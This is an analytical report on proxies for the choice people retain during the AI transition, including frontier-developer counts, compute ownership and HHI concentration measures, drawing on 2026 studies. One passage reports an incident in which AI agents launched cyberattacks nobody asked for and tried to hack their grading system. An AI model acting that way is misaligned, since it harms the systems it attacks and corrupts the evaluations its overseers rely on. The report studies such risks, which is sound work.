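# Indicators of How Much Choice People Retain During the AI Transition

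## What the indicators are meant to measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, sort job applications, advise officials and carry out research, and people keep handing them more of this work. The AI transition is the period in which such systems take over much of the work, and many of the decisions, that people used to handle themselves. Some researchers worry that people could lose the ability to change course during this period without any dramatic event, such as an AI system rebelling. Each handover could make sense to the person who approved it, but by the end nobody would be able to undo their combined effect.

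Retained choice is the range of futures that people, acting through their institutions, can still bring about or move away from. It is awkward to measure because it concerns what could happen, and only what does happen leaves a record. Suppose two tax offices let an AI system pick which returns to audit, and for a year the staff in both accept every pick. One office still employs auditors who could pick the returns themselves, and its director could tell them to start tomorrow. The other let its auditors go. Only the first office can still choose to stop relying on the system, but the two offices have identical records for the year.

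Retained choice can't be measured directly, so anyone who wants to track it needs indicators, or proxies, which are measurable things they expect to change along with it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that claims about people losing influence are very hard to pin down, because one has to define what it means for a group to want something and then reason about counterfactuals. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes episodic power, which an actor exercises, from dispositional power, the capacities an actor has whether or not it ever uses them. The paper limits its proposed index to episodic power, whereas retained choice is mostly a matter of unexercised capacities.

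A direct measure is possible in theory. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a metric of human power using the possible states of the world, the actions open to people, the likely consequences of those actions, and the goals people might conceivably pursue. Someone could specify all of these for a toy model, but not for a country. The metric also omits how one person's power affects what other people can achieve, which is a large part of politics.

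Retained choice also depends on whether people can regain influence later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence now from permanently losing any realistic means of regaining it. A society in the first condition is badly off but can recover. The words "or change away from" in the definition cover this distinction, so people retain more choice in a bad arrangement they can leave than in a pleasant one they can't.

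### Why people might want to keep their options open

*Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, makes the best-known case for preserving choice. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every domain. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for an intermediate state from which a society can steer itself towards something close to the best future, without yet knowing what that future is. Past generations were confident about their utopias, and most of those utopias now look horrible, so he argues that a utopia designed today would probably look just as bad to later and wiser people. He also rejects fixing urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to rank them. He recommends putting society in a good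 position instead, much as a teenager with no career in mind can still get an education.

MacAskill's provisional list of what such a position requires includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, "preserving optionality" so that many different futures stay possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Optionality and stability are in tension, because a society that kept every option would keep the option of a permanent dictatorship. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compared his aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. On that reading, the goal is to preserve a society's ability to go on choosing and correcting, which may require closing off some futures.

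People who are sure they know which future is best won't be persuaded by this, since they lose little when the alternatives disappear. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, gives a simpler reason to protect agency in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): people use it to pursue everything else they value. That argument doesn't depend on any view about the far future.

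### From a list of metrics to five proxies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that even incremental progress in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People have some explicit control over these systems through voting and consumer choice. They also influence them less directly, because the systems need human labour and thought, and this influence fades as AI replaces both. The paper proposed ways to track the loss, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, the role of AI in making law and policy, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect political outcomes.

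Others have since proposed plans for indicators. Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, called for a representative portfolio of indicators, with some allowance for important things that are hard to measure. Duvenaud described an effort to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, involving Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. Kim and colleagues worked out the concepts for a composite index, which combines many indicators into a single score, and left the choice of its contents to a later panel of experts. Yet in April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) that there were still no widely accepted metrics. They offered their own, which track the groups of people and AI systems whose agreement is enough to settle a decision.

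There are more proposals than measurements, then. Five proxies come closer to things that somebody already counts or could start counting, and each has a supposed path to retained choice:

- The number of independent frontier developers, organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability: where there are several, a government or customer that objects to one can turn to another.
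- The concentration of compute, the computing capacity of AI chips: whoever owns the chips can decide who gets to train and run advanced models.
- State and democratic capacity: the public can change course through politics only if voters can replace a government and the new government can carry out its decisions.
- The share of decisions that people delegate to AI: each decision that an AI system settles is one fewer point at which a person could have gone the other way.
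- Fallback capacity, meaning how well, how soon and for how long people can do a task with the AI unavailable or switched off: an organisation that can't work without its AI can't credibly threaten to turn it off.

Concentrated compute can reduce people's choices in at least two ways. First, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems, so outsiders lose the means to test those claims and develop alternatives. Second, *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Luigi Zingales's view that a dominant firm has both the money and the motive to buy political influence, which then protects its dominance. Compute also affects the number of developers. *Prioritization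 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports the concern that incumbents can use chokepoints in compute and distribution to put pressure on new labs. The measures of compute concentration and the number of developers may therefore move together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

The reasoning for fallback capacity comes from Boudreaux, who notes that people might get a chance to take back control but no longer have the skills to use it.

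All of these paths are plausible, but nobody can check their strength directly because there is no independent measure of retained choice to compare a proxy with. Kim and colleagues also warn that people often measure power by reducing it to resources such as money, and counting chips can repeat this mistake.

### Heavy use of AI is not the same as lost choice

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the most damaging objection to this work, which is that many proposed metrics, such as measures of AI adoption, do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, that alone would not show that programmers had lost anything important, because they might be building things they could never have built before. Kulveit and colleagues had already listed as an open question how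 to tell when AI helpfully augments people and when it displaces their influence.

The LessWrong post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews, people's own reports, and checks on whether human overseers merely rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions. It also proposes asking how well people can predict what a system will do. Someone who can operate a very powerful system but can't predict its effects has little power to choose outcomes.

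*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, not just how much. It analysed real conversations and found, for example, assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority figure. In data from users who gave feedback, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, but the study could not determine why, and these users may not be representative. The study covers individuals, not the collective decisions that most of the five proxies concern.

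Anthropic, an AI company, writes in its summary of the study that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but tend to rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on the output. A survey that asked people to report, straight after a conversation, whether the AI had helped them could therefore show improvement while the problem got worse.

The objection applies most strongly to the delegated share of decisions. It applies much less to the count of developers or the concentration of compute, because neither measures adoption. Measuring fallback capacity partly answers the objection, because it distinguishes between the two tax offices, which both delegate everything although only one could stop.

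Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people could keep control of the things they care about, such as a dependable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems that help provide them. For example, a town council might have no say over how an AI system sets the valves in the waterworks from minute to minute. It would still be in control at the level that matters to it if it could decide what the water should cost and how clean it should be, and reliably get what it decided. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control.

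This seems right but incomplete, because much depends on how goals are set. Boudreaux describes agenda control, in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes which options people see, so the options it leaves out are never considered. A council that chose its water policy this way would get what it asked for every time but might have very little choice. Chin and colleagues also count the inability to set or reset goals as a loss of control, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Indicators should therefore count decisions about goals separately from decisions about means, since a high delegated share is tolerable for valve settings but not for policies.

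### Five tests for a candidate indicator

Before anyone acts on an indicator, it should pass five tests.

An indicator needs a causal path to choice, meaning that someone can explain, step by step, how a change in the number would change what people are able to do. The number of AI papers a country publishes fails this test because it could double without giving the country's citizens any more say over anything.

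An indicator needs a known direction, so that a rise always means more choice or always means less. The count of frontier developers does not clearly have one. MacAskill wants power widely distributed, partly because he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection. But he concedes that many people who worry about existential risk prefer concentration, and that their view is "not an insane" one. Their argument is that if any one actor could build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible bioweapon, having fewer actors means fewer chances of a disaster that ends all choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither concentration nor diffusion as automatically safe. A fair reading is that more developers means more alternatives if the risk of catastrophe stays the same, but the count alone can't show whether it does.

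Stating the denominator matters most when an indicator is a share. "AI makes 30 percent of decisions" is meaningless unless readers know which decisions are counted. The share is probably close to 100 percent already if the total includes every spam filter verdict, but it is far lower if the total includes only the decisions of heads of government.

An indicator has to appear while people still have enough time to respond. Suppose a statistic appears 18 months after the events it describes, and a regulator then needs 12 months to act. The statistic can give useful warning only of changes that take more than two and a half years to become irreversible.

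Finally, an indicator should be hard to game, meaning that it should be hard to change the figure without changing what it stands for. If a law capped the share of decisions that a bank may leave to AI, the bank could hire someone to click "approve" on each one. The reported share would fall, but people would have no more say than before. Douglas adds that governments may themselves have incentives to reduce human influence in the long run, so the people who publish an indicator may not be neutral about what it shows.

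### How to read a concentration figure

Two of the proxies, developers and compute, raise the question of how evenly a few holders divide something between them. A bare count answers it badly, because four equal companies and one giant with three tiny rivals both count as four. The usual remedy is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To compute it, square each holder's percentage share and add up the squares. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give

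40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The index ranges from near 0, when there are very many tiny holders, to 10,000, when there is only one. Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight, so a holder with 40 percent adds sixteen times as much to the index as a holder with 10 percent.

Most people would find an HHI of 3,000 hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same concentration. The effective number is 10,000 divided by the HHI. For the four holders here, it is 10,000 / 3,000, or about 3.3.

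| Shares (percent) | HHI | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 20, 15, 10, 5, and the rest among very many tiny holders | 750 | 13.3 |

Two very different situations can have the same score. The second and third rows do, even though one holder has half of everything in the third. The last row has the same four holders as the second, but their shares are measured against a total twice as large, such as all the AI chips in the world instead of those in one country. The effective number quadruples although nothing about the holders has changed, so a concentration figure is close to useless without its denominator.

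The formula also treats every holder as independent. Suppose the holder with 20 percent rents its chips from the holder with 40 percent and would have to stop work if the larger holder cut it off. The two should arguably count as one holder when measuring retained choice. The shares then become 60, 30 and 10, the HHI rises to 4,600, and the effective number drops to about 2.2.

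## Count the independent frontier developers

Based on published figures for 2026, the number of frontier developers could be as low as two or as high as 47. Most of that spread comes from the cut-off for how good a developer's best model has to be for the developer to count.

### Where to put the cut-off

In the widest count, from the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. The 47 can include developers whose models are far below the best.

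The brief also gives a much narrower count, which includes only developers with a model on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a buyer can get at each price. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good for less money. The number of developers on it rose from 2 to 8 in about three years.

The OECD's count of eight differs somewhat from a count of frontier developers in this report's sense. Suppose one model scores 90 and costs $10, a second scores 60 and costs 20 cents, and a third scores 85 and costs $12. The first two are on the line, but the third is off it because the first is both better and cheaper. Yet the third model's developer is much closer than the second's to being able to build the best model in the world. The OECD's count is useful to a customer shopping for value, but it is a doubtful guide for a government that wants to know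 who can build the most capable systems.

For that purpose, the cut-off should be based on capability alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. That makes two developers at the frontier, or three if the cut-off is set slightly below the top score.

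The gap a developer is allowed behind the best model is easier to think about in days than in index points. It can be measured as how long ago the best model anywhere was as good as the developer's best model is now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A 90-day cut-off therefore excludes both, a 100-day cut-off includes only Kimi, and a 180-day cut-off includes both. No cut-off is obviously right, so whoever publishes the count should choose several in advance and report the count at each.

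A count of frontier developers misses both turnover among them and models that outsiders can't test. The OECD found that models stay on its frontier for only a few months, and a list of eight developers that keeps changing suggests a more open field than one with the same eight names every year. Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff looks weaker than it is.

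### What the shares are shares of

An HHI needs shares of something, and for AI developers the published figures use very different things.

The lowest figure is based on each developer's share of models released. The supply-chain paper *Artificial Intelligence* reports an HHI of about 490 for 2025, from a list of 164 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a stricter list of 95 notable models for that year, of which OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Summing the squared shares on that list gives roughly 900. Both lists come from Epoch AI's data, so the choice of list alone nearly doubles the index. Releases are also an odd basis for shares, because Tsinghua University and DeepSeek count equally on the Stanford list, with four models each.

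Usage is a better indicator because it shows which developers people depend on. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates an HHI of 1,149 for 20 July 2026 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. No provider had more than 19 percent. But Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered OpenRouter as a data source for *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that its range of models and user base were limited, and that its figures were skewed towards models with no programming interface elsewhere. Developers that sell mostly direct to customers will look smaller on OpenRouter than they are, so 1,149 is probably too low for the whole market.

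*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures concentration in inference services, the business of running trained models for customers. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. The four largest firms still had 81 percent of the market. Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the old US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. US agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated.

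One can also group the models by their developers' nationality. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that this index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

| What the shares divide | Period | HHI | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models released, by developer (164 models) | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Notable models released, by developer (95 models) | 2025 | about 900 | 11 |
| OpenRouter usage, by provider | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
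| Inference services, by provider | early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Inference services, by provider | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Models released, by country | 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Models released, by country | 2025 | about 4,040 | 2.5 |
| Models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only 23 models. Its index of 5,539 is consistent with three countries releasing 16, 6 and 1 of them. If two of the 16 had come from the country with six, the index would have been 4,934. The 2025 row is more reliable because it covers 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, which alone contribute about 4,040 to the index. Concentration by country has probably risen since 2023, but by less than the increase in the headline figures.

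The best HHI for measuring retained choice would use shares of usage across all sales channels and include only developers that pass a stated capability cut-off. However, the OECD notes that market shares are hard to obtain. Until companies disclose them, an HHI based on releases mostly measures how many organisations are trying to compete, so an effective number of 20 doesn't mean that customers have 20 good alternatives.

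### Whether the developers are independent

Every figure so far counts each company as separate. But a company's independence depends on who owns it, who supplies it, which government can give it orders, and whether its models behave differently from other companies' models.

Anthropic is a good example because it had to disclose its ties to Amazon and Google in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. When its shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while its stake is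 at or below 12 percent.

None of this stock carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Either way, Amazon and Google don't control Anthropic through their shares, so it counts as independent on ownership.

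The supplier test is harder to pass. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it buys. Its compute commitments to all suppliers came to $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another supplier, SpaceX, also develops rival models. Anthropic is paying it $1.25 billion a month through 2029, SiliconANGLE reports.

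Anthropic depends on the same companies to reach its customers. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee and, as Lichtenberg quotes from the prospectus, gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google has further leverage because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

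A practical test of whether Anthropic depends on its rivals is whether it could still train and run its models after losing any one supplier. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, so losing one would hurt it badly but might not stop it. Google and Amazon would also hurt their own investments by cutting it off, since their stakes were worth about $147 billion and $161 billion at the offering price. A slowdown is a more realistic danger than a cutoff. The prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, which in a shortage could slow Anthropic down even if no one meant to harm it.

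Few developers publish this much. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a partial substitute from public documents. They started with 36 model providers and used a language model to extract who invests in, supplies or owns whom. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Someone counting developers could use it to find ties worth checking, but it leaves out private deals and doesn't show whether a customer could manage without its supplier.

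Frontier development is most concentrated when developers are counted by country. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. One government therefore has legal authority over all the frontier developers. Someone in Brazil who wants an alternative to an American supplier has to accept a less capable model, however many American companies are competing.

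### What a silent stake does to the index

The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop adapted the HHI to partial ownership. Their modified HHI starts with the ordinary index and adds something for each pair of firms in which the people running one have a reason to care about the other's profits:

MHHI = HHI + the sum of (w × s₁ × s₂) over all such pairs

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two firms' percentage shares. The weight w is how much the people who control the first firm value a dollar of the second firm's profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's profit. Each pair enters twice, once from each firm's side, because the two weights can differ.

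In the earlier example, four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the ordinary HHI is 3,000. Suppose the largest firm buys a quarter of the firm with the 20 percent share. If the stake is silent, the largest firm collects a quarter of the smaller firm's profits but has no say in running it. The largest firm then puts a weight of 0.25 on the smaller firm's profits, while the smaller firm still puts no weight on the largest firm's. This adds 0.25 × 40 × 20 = 200 to the index, which rises to 3,200, and the effective number of firms falls from 3.3 to 3.1.

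Now suppose the same stake brings full control. The largest firm keeps all of each dollar it earns but only 25 cents of each dollar the smaller firm earns, so when it makes decisions for the smaller firm, it values its own profits four times as much as the smaller firm's. The amount added to the index becomes (0.25 + 4) × 40 × 20 = 3,400, which raises the index to 6,400 and lowers the effective number to 1.6.

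That is worse than a complete merger, which would give 4,600, because a company that controls a rival but owns only a quarter of it can profit by ruining the rival. The formula exaggerates this effect, since it assumes that the controlling firm ignores the other shareholders completely, and company law usually gives them some protection.

If Google and Anthropic each had 15 percent of a market, a silent 13.4 percent stake by Google in Anthropic would add about 30 points to the modified HHI. The same stake with full control would add about 1,710, so Google's lack of votes makes a large difference. But the formula covers only ownership. It gives a supplier that owns no shares a weight of zero, even if that supplier could shut the developer down, so a low modified HHI can't replace the supplier test.

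### When different models fail together

Developers can have separate owners and suppliers and still offer people little real choice if their models make the same mistakes. Suppose five banks screen loan applications with models from five different developers, and each model wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. With the same count of five developers, all five banks would reject one good applicant in 100,000 if the models' errors were unrelated, and one in ten if the errors were identical.

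Evaluators can test whether two models' errors are independent by giving both the same questions and comparing the share that both get wrong with the share expected by chance. Two models that each fail on 10 percent of questions should both fail on 1 percent if their errors are independent. If they both fail on 6 percent, the second model is a much weaker check on the first than its 10 percent failure rate suggests.

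There is also a way to express the overlap as an effective number. If n models have equally large errors and every pair has the same correlation r, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.7. With 50 models it is 1.96, and it stays below 2 however many developers are added. So past a certain point, a new developer adds choice only if its models differ from the existing ones.

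Some correlation is likely because developers train on much of the same public text and some build directly on one another's models. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations which compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models have become a distinct layer of the industry. In their data, one such group, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads (16.4 percent) for models released between August 2024 and August 2025, but counting it as an independent developer would be an error.

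Dangerous behaviour may be correlated across developers too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading their performance. He acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A customer who left one developer over such an incident might meet the same problem at the next. This is an executive's account of a handful of cases, and it doesn't give a rate to use in the formula.

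### Open-weight models as a fallback supply

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines, and the developer can't take those copies back. Customers can therefore fall back on open-weight models if the leading companies raise prices, refuse to serve them or shut down. The models' lag behind closed ones shows how much capability customers would give up by switching.

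The lag in general capability is short. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Raschka's December estimate of 93 days is shorter, but he used a different method, so the two figures don't establish that the gap has since narrowed.

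The lag is longer on some of the tasks for which people would most need a fallback. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. A plausible explanation is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, in which case the private figure is the better guide to how a model will do on real work.

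People do use the fallback of open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth, whereas almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the famous open model of January 2025. Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface was processing at the end of March.

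But a downloaded model still needs chips to run on. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in mid-2026 that the world's capacity to run models was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, so a large customer that had to switch quickly might find no spare capacity. Open weights also guarantee access only to models already released. If the few companies behind the best ones stopped releasing them, the lag would start growing immediately, and an indicator based on past releases would give no warning.

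### Whether more developers means more choice

A person who dislikes one developer's terms is better off with eight alternatives than with two, but having more developers makes it harder for a society to get every developer to stop, because all of them must agree. If each developer independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a halt, the chance that all would accept would be 81 percent with two developers, 43 percent with eight, and less than 1 percent with 47.

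Amodei's plan for slowing AI development has the same structure. Anthropic adopted the first step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for anyone else. Limiting the rate of progress requires coordination across the industry, some of which is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The last step requires agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If he is right, each additional rival gives every developer another reason to keep going.

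A short open-weight lag causes the same problem. It makes the fallback better but limits what the leaders could achieve by halting on their own. If they stopped while everyone else continued at the same speed, open-weight developers would reach the leaders' current level in about four months. Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide a year or two for safety work, but leaders with followers that close can't gain that much time unless the followers slow down too.

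One good reply is that the independence assumption is too gloomy. Developers watch each other, and a company that refuses to stop alone may be glad to stop if others do too. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare moment of agreement among the major labs in September 2026, though other forces were still pushing for speed. Another good reply is that governments can replace many agreements with one law. The developers at the very top are all American, so the US government could bind them all. For a wider halt, the number of governments would matter more than the number of companies.

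The other reply is that having few developers makes a halt easier to arrange but doesn't make anyone want one. A lone developer could stop whenever it liked, but its customers would have nowhere else to go, and no competitor could show that a safer way of working was possible. Amodei makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when Anthropic recruits people because of some responsible practice, other companies become interested in adopting it, which can only happen if there are several companies. He also calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He runs one of the companies that would have to pause, which is a reason to discount that view somewhat, but his point about recruitment doesn't depend on his view of a pause.

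More independent developers make it easier for people to leave a bad supplier but harder to stop AI development, unless a government can bind all the developers. Whether a higher count is better depends on which of these choices people will need most. Both are part of retained choice, so a single count scored as "higher is better" would mislead. It would be more accurate to publish two figures: how many independent developers a customer could switch to within a stated capability lag, and how many companies or governments would have to agree before development stopped.

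## Measure who owns and controls compute

Developers need chips to train their models, and customers who fall back on open-weight models need chips to run them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

That sounds like a tight oligopoly. Yet the same estimates give an HHI well below the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration.

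### From chip sales to ownership shares

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue, average prices and outside reports to estimate how many chips each maker sold. It then estimates how many of those chips went to each buyer.

Nvidia is the difficult case because it made most of the world's AI compute and has many customers. It has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each spends. Epoch therefore uses analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of that revenue. Epoch assumes that Microsoft bought only data-centre products, which makes its share of data-centre revenue 19 / 0.88, or about 22 percent.

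Epoch checks the results against the buyers' reported investment. The analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At that share, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's investment in 2025, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13 percent. It also adds 3 to 6 percent to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they pay less per chip than smaller buyers. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, then reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

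Some of these ranges are much wider than others. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes enough about its data centres for Epoch AI to estimate its stock at between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million for TPUs, the chips that Google designs for itself, and that gap of 1.4 million is larger than CoreWeave's entire stock.

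H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. To convert a chip to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory capacity, memory speed and software reliability. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less accurate for running finished models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Owners of the newest chips therefore probably hold a larger share of the world's capacity for running models than of its H100-equivalents.

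The headline figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI described the same data in its newsletter as "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, but it may not last, since Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

Epoch's ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, but its newer sales figures suggest that the shares have changed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch credited every TPU to Google through 2025, but Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Broadcom's target for 2026 implies about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents.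 If they arrive as planned, Anthropic will own more compute than it was using at the end of 2025, when it rented almost all of its compute.

### Why the same shares look both alarming and mild

Calculating the HHI requires each company's share, not just the combined 71 percent. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives rounded totals for the hyperscalers from Epoch's data. The table adds CoreWeave and xAI, the next two owners that Epoch tracks individually, and shows each company's share of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

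| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share (percent) | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 | 78.3 | 1,265 |

The HHI is about 1,265 if the remaining 22 percent belongs to many tiny owners, and about 90 points higher if it belongs to companies as large as CoreWeave. Varying Google's TPU stock across Epoch's range, with everything else fixed, gives an index between about 1,170 and 1,340. A cruder calculation, which gives Google 25 percent and splits 46 percent equally among the other four hyperscalers, gives about 1,150. All of these figures are well below 1,800.

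An HHI of 1,265 corresponds to an effective number of 7.9 owners. If eight owners had equal shares, any five would hold 62.5 percent, so a five-company share of 71 percent is roughly what we would expect from an effective number of eight. The alarming and mild readings of these figures differ only over whether eight is a small number. Eight competitors are usually enough to keep prices down, but eight is a very small number of boards to decide who gets to train the most powerful AI systems, and the three largest owners already hold 55 percent.

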